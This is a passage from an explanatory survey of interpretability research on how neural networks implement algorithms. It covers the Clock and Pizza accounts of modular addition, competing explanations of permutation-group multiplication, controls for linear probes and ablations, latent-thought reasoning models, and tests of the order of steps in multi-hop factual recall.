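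For the learned-attention network, both measures mainly rule out the Pizza. The cosine similarity of the two Clock gradients is cos w(a−b), which averages to zero over all pairs, so a network that followed the formula exactly would have a gradient symmetricity of 0%, not the measured 33%. It would also give the correct answer the same score on every input, making distance irrelevance zero divided by zero. The measured 0.85 must therefore come from departures from the formula. Zhong and colleagues found that the correct scores varied with a+b, which the Clock doesn't predict, and suspected an imperfect final step. They also suggested that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

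Comparing the formulas with the network's scores is also informative, provided that both are tested. For each of three isolated circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, because it shares the term cos w(a+b−c) with the Pizza formula. Someone who had tested only the Clock might have taken 75% as reasonable support for it.

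The comparison can also give the wrong answer when nobody isolates the circles. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) fitted both formulas to the complete scores of a constant-attention network. The Clock formula fitted better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network was still averaging the two points. Most of its neurons also carried a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c) to the scores. For 10+4 modulo 12, cos w(a−b) is −1, so the extra term raises the correct answer's score where the Pizza fails. For 8+6 it is 0.5, so the term slightly lowers a score that was already high. The total therefore depends much less on a−b and resembles a Clock's scores.

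The Pizza formula fitted better (0.99 against 0.85) when Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution from the absolute-value part of the ReLU, which does the doubling. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles in their own network but thought the circles contributed little to its predictions.

### One abstract procedure for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

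The Chinese remainder theorem lets us split a modular sum into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3×4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, we can add 8 and 6 modulo 12 by adding them modulo 3 and modulo 4, which gives 2 both times. Each smaller sum narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers called a coset, here {2, 5, 8, 11} and {2, 6, 10}. The answer is 2, the only number in both sets.

A network that adds modulo 59 can't do exactly this, because 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, it does something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on the circle for a given frequency. A neuron with that frequency is active when the answer falls within its set. Numbers close together on one frequency's circle are scattered on another's, so a few frequencies together single out one answer. The abstract procedure is to take a few frequencies, build neurons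 for each that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer, and add up the neurons' outputs.

If this proposal is right, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of n, which can be tested. McCracken and colleagues derived a bound on how many random frequencies are enough. By that bound, five frequencies modulo 59, or seven modulo 590, are enough to give the correct answer a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability. In trained Clock, Pizza and MLP-only networks, the number of frequencies did closely follow a logarithmic curve. The derivation assumes that the scores have the Clock's form, with no a−b factor. Yip and colleagues' finding suggests that this is a reasonable approximation for complete Pizza networks, but it would be a poor one for a single Pizza circle.

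McCracken and colleagues explain their use of "abstract" with breadth-first search, which explores a network of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of a point, then all of their neighbours. One program may keep its list of points in a queue and another in a linked list, but both carry out breadth-first search. They argue that a Clock and a Pizza can likewise both carry out the approximate theorem.

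### What makes two procedures the same

The Clock and the Pizza, like the two versions of Euclid's method, count as one procedure or two depending on how detailed the description is. Modular addition can be described at three or more levels of detail.

The approximate theorem is the most general. The Clock and the Pizza are more specific, and the Pizza's angle-doubling step can work in more than one way. The formula |cos t| − |sin t| approximates the doubling with two absolute values. Yip and colleagues found that their network used hundreds of neurons instead. Each neuron responds to the midpoint at its own angle φ and writes its output at the angle 2φ. The sum of these outputs approximates the area under a curve, which is proportional to cos w(a+b−c) by a trigonometric identity. For the four frequencies in their main network, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%.

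The levels answer different questions:

| Question | Approximate theorem | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the number of frequencies grow with n? | With log n | No prediction | No prediction |
| With one circle left, do the scores depend on a−b? | No prediction | No | Yes |
| Are the gradients for a and b the same? | No prediction | Usually not | Yes |

Two networks follow the same procedure at a given level if one program's variables and operations describe both, and matching interventions have the predicted effects in both. So the claim that two networks "use the same algorithm" is incomplete unless it specifies the level. McCracken and colleagues can be right that one abstract procedure covers both networks even if Zhong and colleagues are right that the networks differ in their steps.

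The choice of level should depend on what the explanation is for. Predicting which sums will fail after damage to one circle requires the more detailed description, while someone estimating how a network would handle a larger modulus may do better with the general one. The disadvantage of a very general description is that fewer results could contradict it. The approximate theorem, for example, would be consistent with almost any finding about how the network combines a and b.

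### Whether the two networks differ in their steps

In a follow-up paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim that does conflict with Zhong and colleagues. They argue that the learned-attention and constant-attention networks follow the same steps, and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in either. Several of them also worked on the approximate-theorem paper, so the follow-up is not an independent check of it.

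Their argument is about the MLP's input. They model a neuron's input before the ReLU as cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+ψ), where φ and ψ are angles fixed by training. If φ=ψ in every neuron with the same frequency, those neurons together receive only the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons receive enough to recover both points separately. Neither case gives the neurons the sum of the angles, which the Clock would supply if attention had already done the multiplication.

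In hundreds of trained networks of each kind, φ and ψ were usually close. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined a learned-attention network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. For one of its frequencies, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs filled a disc, as sums of two points on a circle would.

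Published descriptions of the Clock differ on where the multiplication happens. Zhong and colleagues assign it to attention, while Yip and colleagues describe the MLP as multiplying its inputs. The MLP's input should already form a circle if attention does the multiplication, but should keep the two points separate if the MLP does it. If the input forms a disc instead, that counts against both versions.

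But the disc is hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' earlier experiment removing circles. If the MLP received only the sum of the two points, pairs on opposite sides of the circle should reduce the learned-attention network's accuracy too, yet its accuracy did not depend on a−b. The small remainder of the variation may matter more than its size suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in the learned-attention networks carry a term that depends on a+b, and conclude that attention acts as a weak form of multiplication.

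They also recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two measures on every combination of a, b and c, and found that neither always distinguishes the two kinds of network. They describe the distance between the two kinds as small on both measures. That is fair for distance irrelevance, where a standard statistic for comparing distributions was 0.21, but for gradient symmetricity the statistic was 0.78, which they label a very strong difference in their table.

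The Pizza is therefore a well-supported account of the constant-attention networks, provided it includes the correction at twice the frequency. A pure Clock now looks unlikely for the learned-attention networks. The evidence better fits a mixture in which the network mostly adds the two points and attention contributes some multiplication, but nobody has yet written that mixture as a program and tested it.

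### The dispute over group multiplication

Addition modulo 12 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, subject to a few conditions. Another is S5, the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Two research teams used S5 to train the same kind of network, with one hidden layer and no attention, and came to different conclusions about its algorithm.

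Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Group theory provides ways to assign a matrix ρ(a) to every shuffle a, such that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. The procedure is:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and use the sum of the diagonal entries as the score. It is highest when c=ab.

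For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos w(a+b−c), so the Clock is a special case of this procedure. In Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, the scores the procedure predicts for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the real scores. They also reported that the weights contained the matrices, that the hidden layer contained ρ(ab), and that removing the parts their account relied on destroyed performance.

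Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They proposed that the neurons detect whether a shuffle belongs to a particular coset, which here is a set of shuffles that, for example, all move the fifth card to the same position.

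Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two successive shuffles move the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some position m, and the second moves the card in some position m′ to position 1. The original card ends up in position 1 exactly when m = m′. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracts the value for m from the value for m′. The result is zero only if the positions match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, completely identify the combined shuffle.

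Much of the evidence fits both accounts:

| Finding | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| The scores resemble the sums of diagonal entries | Predicted | Predicted |
| Removing the relevant weights or neurons ruins performance | Predicted | Predicted |
| Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduces accuracy to 0%, and reversing both leaves it at 100% | Predicted | Predicted |
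| Each input's contribution to a neuron is nearly constant within a coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value improves the network | Not predicted | Predicted |

The scores fit both accounts because, as Stander and colleagues proved, the number of cosets that ab and c share correlates with the sums of diagonal entries. They presented the sign reversals as tests of their own account, but these tests can't distinguish between the two accounts. Reversing the sign of one matrix reverses the product's sign and makes the correct answer score lowest, while reversing both leaves the product unchanged.

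The test with absolute values is more informative. A coset neuron has to distinguish zero from everything else, but the ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs additional neurons to make up for the lost information. When Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which keeps that information, in 128 trained networks, the average loss (the error that training minimises) fell from about 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻¹³. The matrix account doesn't specify how the hidden layer multiplies, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement. That is a weakness in the hypothesis as stated, but it doesn't prove that the network never multiplies matrices.

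Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed and that explains why each saw what it did. In S5, one important set of matrices acts on a four-dimensional space, where five evenly spaced vectors take the place of the five cards. Every matrix in the set merely rearranges these five vectors. If x and y are the two shuffles, p is a fixed vector that the network has learned, and u and v each stand for one of the five vectors, the score for a candidate z is:

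score(z) = −Σ uᵀρ(z)v · ReLU[uᵀρ(x)p − pᵀρ(y)v]

The sum runs over all 25 pairs of u and v. Since ρ(x) only rearranges the five vectors, the term uᵀρ(x)p takes at most five values, one for each coset. This accounts for the nearly constant contributions that Stander and colleagues observed. The subtraction inside the ReLU is their test for matching positions. The matrices are also in the formula, as Chughtai and colleagues claimed, but each neuron receives only scalars derived from them. No intermediate variable holds the product ρ(xy).

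Wu and colleagues also used their explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each network, and for 45% of the S5 networks it was at least 95%. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. The lower guarantees for the other networks could mean that the explanation is incomplete, or only that the calculation sets the minimum too low.

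## Testing whether a decodable variable is used

Probes are the obvious way to look for a candidate procedure's intermediate variables. But a probe can decode a variable that the network never computed, or one that it computed but never used.

### How a probe can find a variable that nothing uses

In a network that computes (a+b)×c, a linear probe can do the addition itself. Suppose h is the activation vector, and the weights u and v satisfy u·h = a and v·h = b. A probe with weights u+v then reads a+b perfectly, but the weights u−v and 2u+3v read a−b and 2a+3b equally well. A simple check is therefore to probe for a few such combinations that no candidate procedure uses. If they can be decoded as accurately as a+b, the probe results give no reason to single out the sum.

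A product such as a×c is harder to read with a linear probe, because no weighted sum of a and c equals it. But activations may also contain many non-linear functions of the inputs, which a linear probe can combine, and a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the multiplying itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's hidden states can't contain information that the complete input lacks, so a probe can only show that the network has made that information more accessible.

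A network can also compute a variable without using it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. Hu and colleagues cite a study that found the same thing in human vision. An object's category could be decoded from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

### Controls for a probe

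The simplest control is to predict the variable from the raw inputs. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes of a language model with a classifier that uses only short character sequences from the text. If the two do equally well, the probe's success is little evidence about the model. The result also depends on how the inputs are encoded. A linear model that receives a number as a single input can't compute its square, but one that receives a separate yes-or-no input for each possible number can, by learning one weight per number. Networks receive tokens, which are closer to the yes-or-no inputs.

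The next control is to probe an untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture but random weights. Its layers still compute hundreds of arbitrary non-linear functions of the inputs, which a probe can combine. Whatever a probe can read from the untrained copy is therefore not evidence of learning.

A probe may also succeed by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with random labels. The real task was to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, every distinct word received a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could only learn the tags word by word. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

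| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer does nearly as well on tags that have no linguistic content. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

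That explanation also exposes a weakness of control tasks. The random tag depends on the word's identity, so a high control score can come from the activations as well as from the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method for a related reason. Its own probe scored 74% on random tags and looked like the least selective of those compared, but another test suggested the opposite. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed an alternative based on description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports one of their comparisons, in which accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description length was 85 kilobits for the real tags and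 470 for the random ones.

Random labels for an algorithm's variables should let the probe use any shortcut it could use with the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patches from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control. For a sum, one could similarly give each pair (a, b) a fixed random number and see whether the probe learns it. It also helps to test the probe on pairs that never appear in its training data, since it can't have memorised them.

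Researchers can also try to decode the variable from a trained model that lacks the proposed mechanism. If they can decode it just as well there, then decoding it from the original model is not evidence for the mechanism.

A variable can pass all these tests without the network using it, so the last step is to intervene on the variable. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, another early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected those predictions.

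### Base-digit extraction

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran most of this sequence on a task with an explicit candidate procedure. A network receives a number N, a number base B and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at zero. It has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

y = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down. For N=255, B=10 and D=1, the steps are:

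1. Raise B to the power D, which gives 10.
2. Divide N by the result, which gives 25.5.
3. Round down to 25.
4. Take the remainder after dividing by 10, which gives 5, the tens digit of 255.

Three 10-layer transformers were trained from different random starting weights, on numbers N up to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30. On combinations of N and B that were not in the training data, the networks gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on average.

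The test prompts gave N, then B, then D, followed by a marker after which the network wrote a two-digit answer. The position of D's digit therefore has access to all three inputs and is a natural place for the intermediate steps. Linear probes seemed to find them there, in a plausible order (the first layer is layer 0):

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² from activations | R² from raw N, B and D |
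|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The gap between the last two columns is weaker evidence than it looks that the network computes these quantities, because the raw-input model could only take weighted sums of N, B and D, which predict powers and quotients poorly. The untrained networks were a harder test. The intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable from them, in some cases almost as well as after training. For the two quotients at D's position, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained R² and a perfect score.

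Memorisation may be part of the reason. The probes' data contained only ten values of B, and so a few dozen combinations of B and D. Darade and Thorat split the data at random, so the same combinations would appear in both the training and test sets. A probe could then predict B^D by recognising the combination, even in an untrained network.

#### Blocking attention to D's position

To find out what the network uses, Darade and Thorat first stopped the output positions from attending to D's position at selected layers, and left everything else unchanged:

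| Layers with attention blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Attention in layer 1 matters most. Blocking attention in layers 2 to 9 causes a drop of about nine percentage points, and also blocking it in layer 1 causes a further drop of 56. Attention in layer 1 reads D's position as it stands after layer 0, whereas the quotients are most readable after layer 2. This is evidence against the idea that the output positions read the quotient only once it is finished, but it doesn't rule out that they use a quotient, because the quotients are already quite readable in the early layers.

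#### Patching the route

Patching can show what the output positions receive. The input that receives the patch is called the "original prompt" here, since "base" already means B in this task. Darade and Thorat ran the network on the original prompt but, at every layer, replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from D's position with those from a donor prompt. They left D's residual stream unchanged, so only the replaced keys and values carried the donor's information.

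Suppose the original prompt is N=255, B=10, D=1, with the answer 5. If the route carries the rounded quotient, the output positions should take the donor's quotient and find its remainder modulo the original 10. If it carries only D, the output positions should use the donor's D with the original N and B. The last column gives the results over all the prompts tested:

| Change in the donor | Prediction if the route carries ⌊N/B^D⌋ | Prediction if it carries only D | Measured result |
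|---|---|---|---|
| N becomes 387 | 8 (from 38) | 5 | 100% kept the original answer |
| B becomes 8 | 1 (from 31) | 5 | 100% kept the original answer |
| D becomes 2 | 2 (from 2) | 2 | 99.84% changed to the donor's answer |

The donors that differed in B also rule out B^D as the message. With B=8, that message would be 8, and the output positions would divide 255 by 8, round down to 31 and answer 1.

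The donors that differed in D also show that the patch works, so the lack of any effect from N and B is unlikely to be a technical failure. The output positions use D, or something equivalent to it, from D's position, but do not use the quotients that the probes found there.

Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections between positions that was enough for the task. Keeping about 28% of the possible connections preserved 93.4% accuracy. In these circuits, N, B and D mostly travelled to the output positions separately. The search doesn't rule out other sets that would work, but 17 of the 18 connections it found were common to all three networks.

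#### What remains open

The paper's title is stronger than its result, as Darade and Thorat acknowledge. They did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D. The network may still divide, round down and take a remainder at those positions, in which case the four-step explanation would be wrong only about where the steps happen.

They also suggest why unused quotients might appear at D's position. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that help the output positions combine the three inputs could produce similar quantities elsewhere as a by-product. If so, the quotient at D's position would be unused even though the network uses a quotient somewhere else. Researchers therefore need to specify the position when they claim that a variable is used or unused.

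### Models that reason in hidden states

Some language models do part of their reasoning in vectors, called latent thoughts, rather than in words. At each step of this reasoning, the model feeds a vector from its own hidden states back in as the next input. People can't read these vectors directly, so researchers have looked for recognisable patterns in them and treated the patterns as evidence of how the models reason.

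*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested two such claims on versions of GPT-2 small. The first concerns Coconut, a 2025 method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent thoughts during training. Its developers reported that, on questions about paths through a graph, the thoughts resemble breadth-first search, with several candidate points considered at once and then narrowed down. The second concerns CODI, which trains a model to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts. On arithmetic word problems, these thoughts seemed to work as a scratchpad for intermediate results.

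Aswal and colleagues compared these models with two controls. The first, "Pause-as-thought", went through the same training stages as Coconut but used fixed, learned vectors in place of the latent thoughts, so it fed nothing back. The second was Coconut with its training stages partly mixed up.

#### The search pattern

To look for search, they measured the probability the model gave to each candidate point in the graph after a given number of thoughts. A spread of 1 means that the candidates are equally likely, and 0 means that one has all the probability:

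| Model | Spread after 1 thought | After 4 | Likeliest candidate leads to the target, after 1 thought | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.47 | 0.14 | 65.1% | 92.9% |
| Pause-as-thought | 0.51 | 0.13 | 64.9% | 97.3% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 90.7% | 70.9% |

Coconut narrows down its candidates, but so does the control that feeds nothing back. Changing the training stages largely removes this pattern, even though the model still feeds its thoughts back. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training stages than on the feedback. Coconut could still be searching, since both models might search in some other way.

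#### The scratchpad pattern

For the scratchpad, Aswal and colleagues converted each thought into its most likely words and checked whether these included a number from the worked solution. They did 41.5% of the time for CODI, compared with 62.1% for pause-as-thought and 28.2% even for a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning.

CODI's thoughts alternate almost perfectly between containing an intermediate result and not containing one. The first thought contains one about 75% of the time, and the second only 0.5% of the time. Coconut and the model trained on written reasoning also alternate, but less sharply. The controls therefore cast more doubt on the decoded numbers than on CODI's strict alternation. But this alternation disappeared when Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B.

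#### Removing the thoughts

They then removed the latent thoughts at test time:

| Model | Graph accuracy | Without thoughts | Arithmetic accuracy | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut doesn't need its thoughts on the graph questions, where the search pattern appears. It depends on them heavily for arithmetic, but the fall to 7.7% doesn't establish that they hold intermediate results. Pause-as-thought has the most readable intermediate results in the comparison, yet loses only five points without its thoughts. A better test of the scratchpad would replace one intermediate result with another and check whether the answer changes as the arithmetic requires.

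Coconut might still use its thoughts on the graph questions when they are available and answer without them when they aren't. Aswal and colleagues tested this by running the model on a different question and restoring the original activations at selected positions. Restoring the thoughts did not bring back the original answer, but restoring the prompt largely did. However, when they amplified the parts of the thoughts to which the model was most sensitive, by up to a hundredfold, answers changed more often than when they did the same with random directions. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but such large amplification may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. The result shows that later computation can respond to the thoughts, but not that it normally does.

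### When an ablation does no harm

A network may use a variable even if an ablation meant to remove it does not impair performance. Other components can compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, or the ablation may have left the variable in place.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines the common practice of deleting the single direction a probe uses and checking whether performance falls. It gives a simple example of how this goes wrong. Suppose the network stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new probe can read y from the second copy, and so can the rest of the network.

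Trained networks behaved similarly. One task was parity, where the network must report whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far. In one network, a probe read the parity with a score of 0.987 before the deletion, and a newly trained probe scored 0.988 afterwards. On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which could suggest that they hardly used the variable.

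Jiang then used the method from *Amnesic Probing*, which deletes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance or a limit is reached. This removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 3.9%. In most of these cases the variable was the network's own answer, read from its last layer, so the network almost certainly needed it, even though the single-direction test had made it look almost unused.

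One network was only an apparent exception. After 23 deletions, a new probe could read the parity no better than chance, but the network solved the task as well as before. This happened in the last of its four layers, and the answer has to come from that layer's output, so the parity must have survived in a form that the linear probe couldn't read.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still decode the depth perfectly. The network depended on how the depth was stored, and the deletion changed that without removing the information.

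Anyone who reports a harmless ablation should therefore train a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe can still decode the variable, the ablation does not show whether the network needs it. Even if the probe fails, the variable may survive in a non-linear form or at another position. The base-digit experiment largely avoids these problems because it replaced all the keys and values on the route, regardless of format, and using a donor with a different D showed that the output positions used them.

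### What probes are still good for

Probes are still an easy way to find candidate variables and places to test them. Darade and Thorat's patching experiment needed a specific hypothesis to test, and without probes they would have had less reason to suspect D's position.

Probes are less reliable for choosing the exact layer. In the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe along one direction was informative throughout the first 16 layers, half the model, but changing the activations along that direction had the largest effect at layer 5. In a 12-layer language model that Jiang trained on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate in the last layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. It is therefore safer to intervene across all the layers where the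 variable is readable.

A probe can also rely on features that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided activations into separate features and compared those the probe used with those the model used. Ablating the features both used changed the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe used.

*Excess Separability* (2026) treats a linear probe's failure as weak evidence that a variable is absent, because the variable may be present in a non-linear form or somewhere else. A more powerful probe would miss less, but it would also be better at computing the variable on its own.

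## Testing the order of the steps

After showing that a network uses certain variables, a researcher still has to show the order in which it computes them. An order claim is a set of statements about pairs of steps, such as "the network computes a+b before it multiplies by c". It only has to be a partial order, which can leave the order of some pairs open. Products-first, for example, doesn't specify which of its two products the network computes first.

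Within one forward pass, one step comes before another if it happens in an earlier layer, or if it happens in the attention block and the other in the MLP of the same layer. A claim about order also has to give the token position of each step, because the wording of a prompt limits what the model can compute at each position. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) compares two wordings of the same question. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the position of "mother" has no access to the word "spouse", so the model can look up the mother there but not yet her husband. In "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", the position of "Mozart" has access to both relations, so both lookups could begin there. A researcher would therefore have to look for the same steps at different token positions in the two prompts.

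### Three measurements of when

Suppose a network follows sum-first. Its layer 4 computes a+b at the position of b, a head in layer 9 copies the sum to the final position, and a later MLP multiplies it by c. Nothing ever deletes the sum from b's position. Three reasonable measurements at that position then give three different answers to the question of when the network has the sum:

| Measurement | Method | Result |
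|---|---|---|
| Where the sum is decodable | Probe the residual stream after each layer | From layer 4 to the last layer |
| Where changing the sum alters the output | Replace only the sum, after one layer at a time | After layers 4 to 8 |
| When the network last reads the sum | Find the last layer after which a replacement still matters | Layer 9 reads it, and no later layer does |

Researchers can get the order wrong if they use different kinds of measurement for different variables. For example, the input c might be decodable from the start even though the network doesn't use it until layer 10.

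The beginning of the middle range is hard to measure because most patches replace the whole residual stream at a position. A patch after layer 1 would swap b itself, so the network would go on to compute a different sum, and the output would change even though the sum did not exist yet at layer 1. One solution is to use a donor with the same b and a different a. The patch then has no effect until something that depends on a has reached b's position.

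The end of the range is easier to interpret. If replacing everything at a position after some layer has no effect, later layers don't rely on anything there that differs between the two inputs. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues use this to follow information through short stories about families in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They change one word in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and patch the original activation back in at one position. If patching the changed word's position restores the original answer, later layers still get the information from there. If patching the final position restores it, all the information that matters has arrived there. At the layers in between, where neither patch works, the information is moving through other positions.

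These measurements can also depend on the direction of the swap. In models that Curth and colleagues trained on the stories, restoring "brother" in a story that now said "uncle" had much less effect than the reverse. The models attended more to "uncle", so information about it had already spread to other positions. Each swap is therefore worth running in both directions.

### The asymmetry test

If a network computes x and then uses it to compute y, changing x should change y, and changing y should not change x. Two other arrangements give different results:

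| Arrangement | Change x, then read y | Change y, then read x |
|---|---|---|
| x feeds y | y changes | x stays the same |
| y feeds x | y stays the same | x changes |
| The network computes each separately from the input | y stays the same | x stays the same |

The reverse half of this test, in which a researcher changes y and checks that x stays intact, is too easy to pass if done carelessly. The architecture prevents a change to y in layer 15 from affecting x in layer 8 or at an earlier token, whatever procedure the network uses. The result is informative only if the researcher changes y as soon as it appears and looks for x in later layers, at positions that y could reach. The change also has to come before x exists, because a copy of x already in the residual stream would remain there whatever happened to y.

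*CaKE* (2025) gives an example of the forward half. The prompt was "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", and the experiment replaced the model's representation of France with one of China. If the model looks up the currency after the country, it should now answer "Renminbi". In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two openly available language models, such swaps produced the matching answer in more than 80% of cases. The models can therefore look up the currency after the point of the swap, using the country as input.

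### The hop-by-hop hypothesis

Factual questions that require more than one lookup have become the main test case for order. Each lookup is called a "hop", and the intermediate result is the "bridge entity". In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the first hop leads to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second leads to Yoko Ono. According to the hop-by-hop hypothesis, a model resolves the hops in sequence, each in later layers than the one before. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), presents a staged process of this kind as the collective finding of recent studies.

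Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) provide much of the early evidence in *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six models. To exclude questions that a model could answer without both hops, they removed any that it still got right without the starting entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). For the main comparison, they kept questions whose first hop the model also answered correctly when asked it alone.

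They looked for the entities with a method called Patchscopes. It takes the activation vector from one layer and position and inserts it into a separate prompt, in place of an "x" at the end of a list of short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation, x"). The model then continues the text. If it names John Lennon, the method counts him as decodable from that vector. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became decodable, for questions the models answered correctly:

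| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appears at "Imagine" several layers before the answer appears at the last token, as the hypothesis predicts. But at the last token, the answer appears before the bridge in three of the four Llama models. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the second hop might use the bridge from the position of "Imagine" without first making a readable copy at the last token. The conclusion therefore depends on which positions researchers compare, so they should choose them before seeing the results.

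The averages also come from partly different questions. Patchscopes detected the bridge at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions and the answer at the last token in 71% to 86%. Comparing the two layers within each question would be more reliable.

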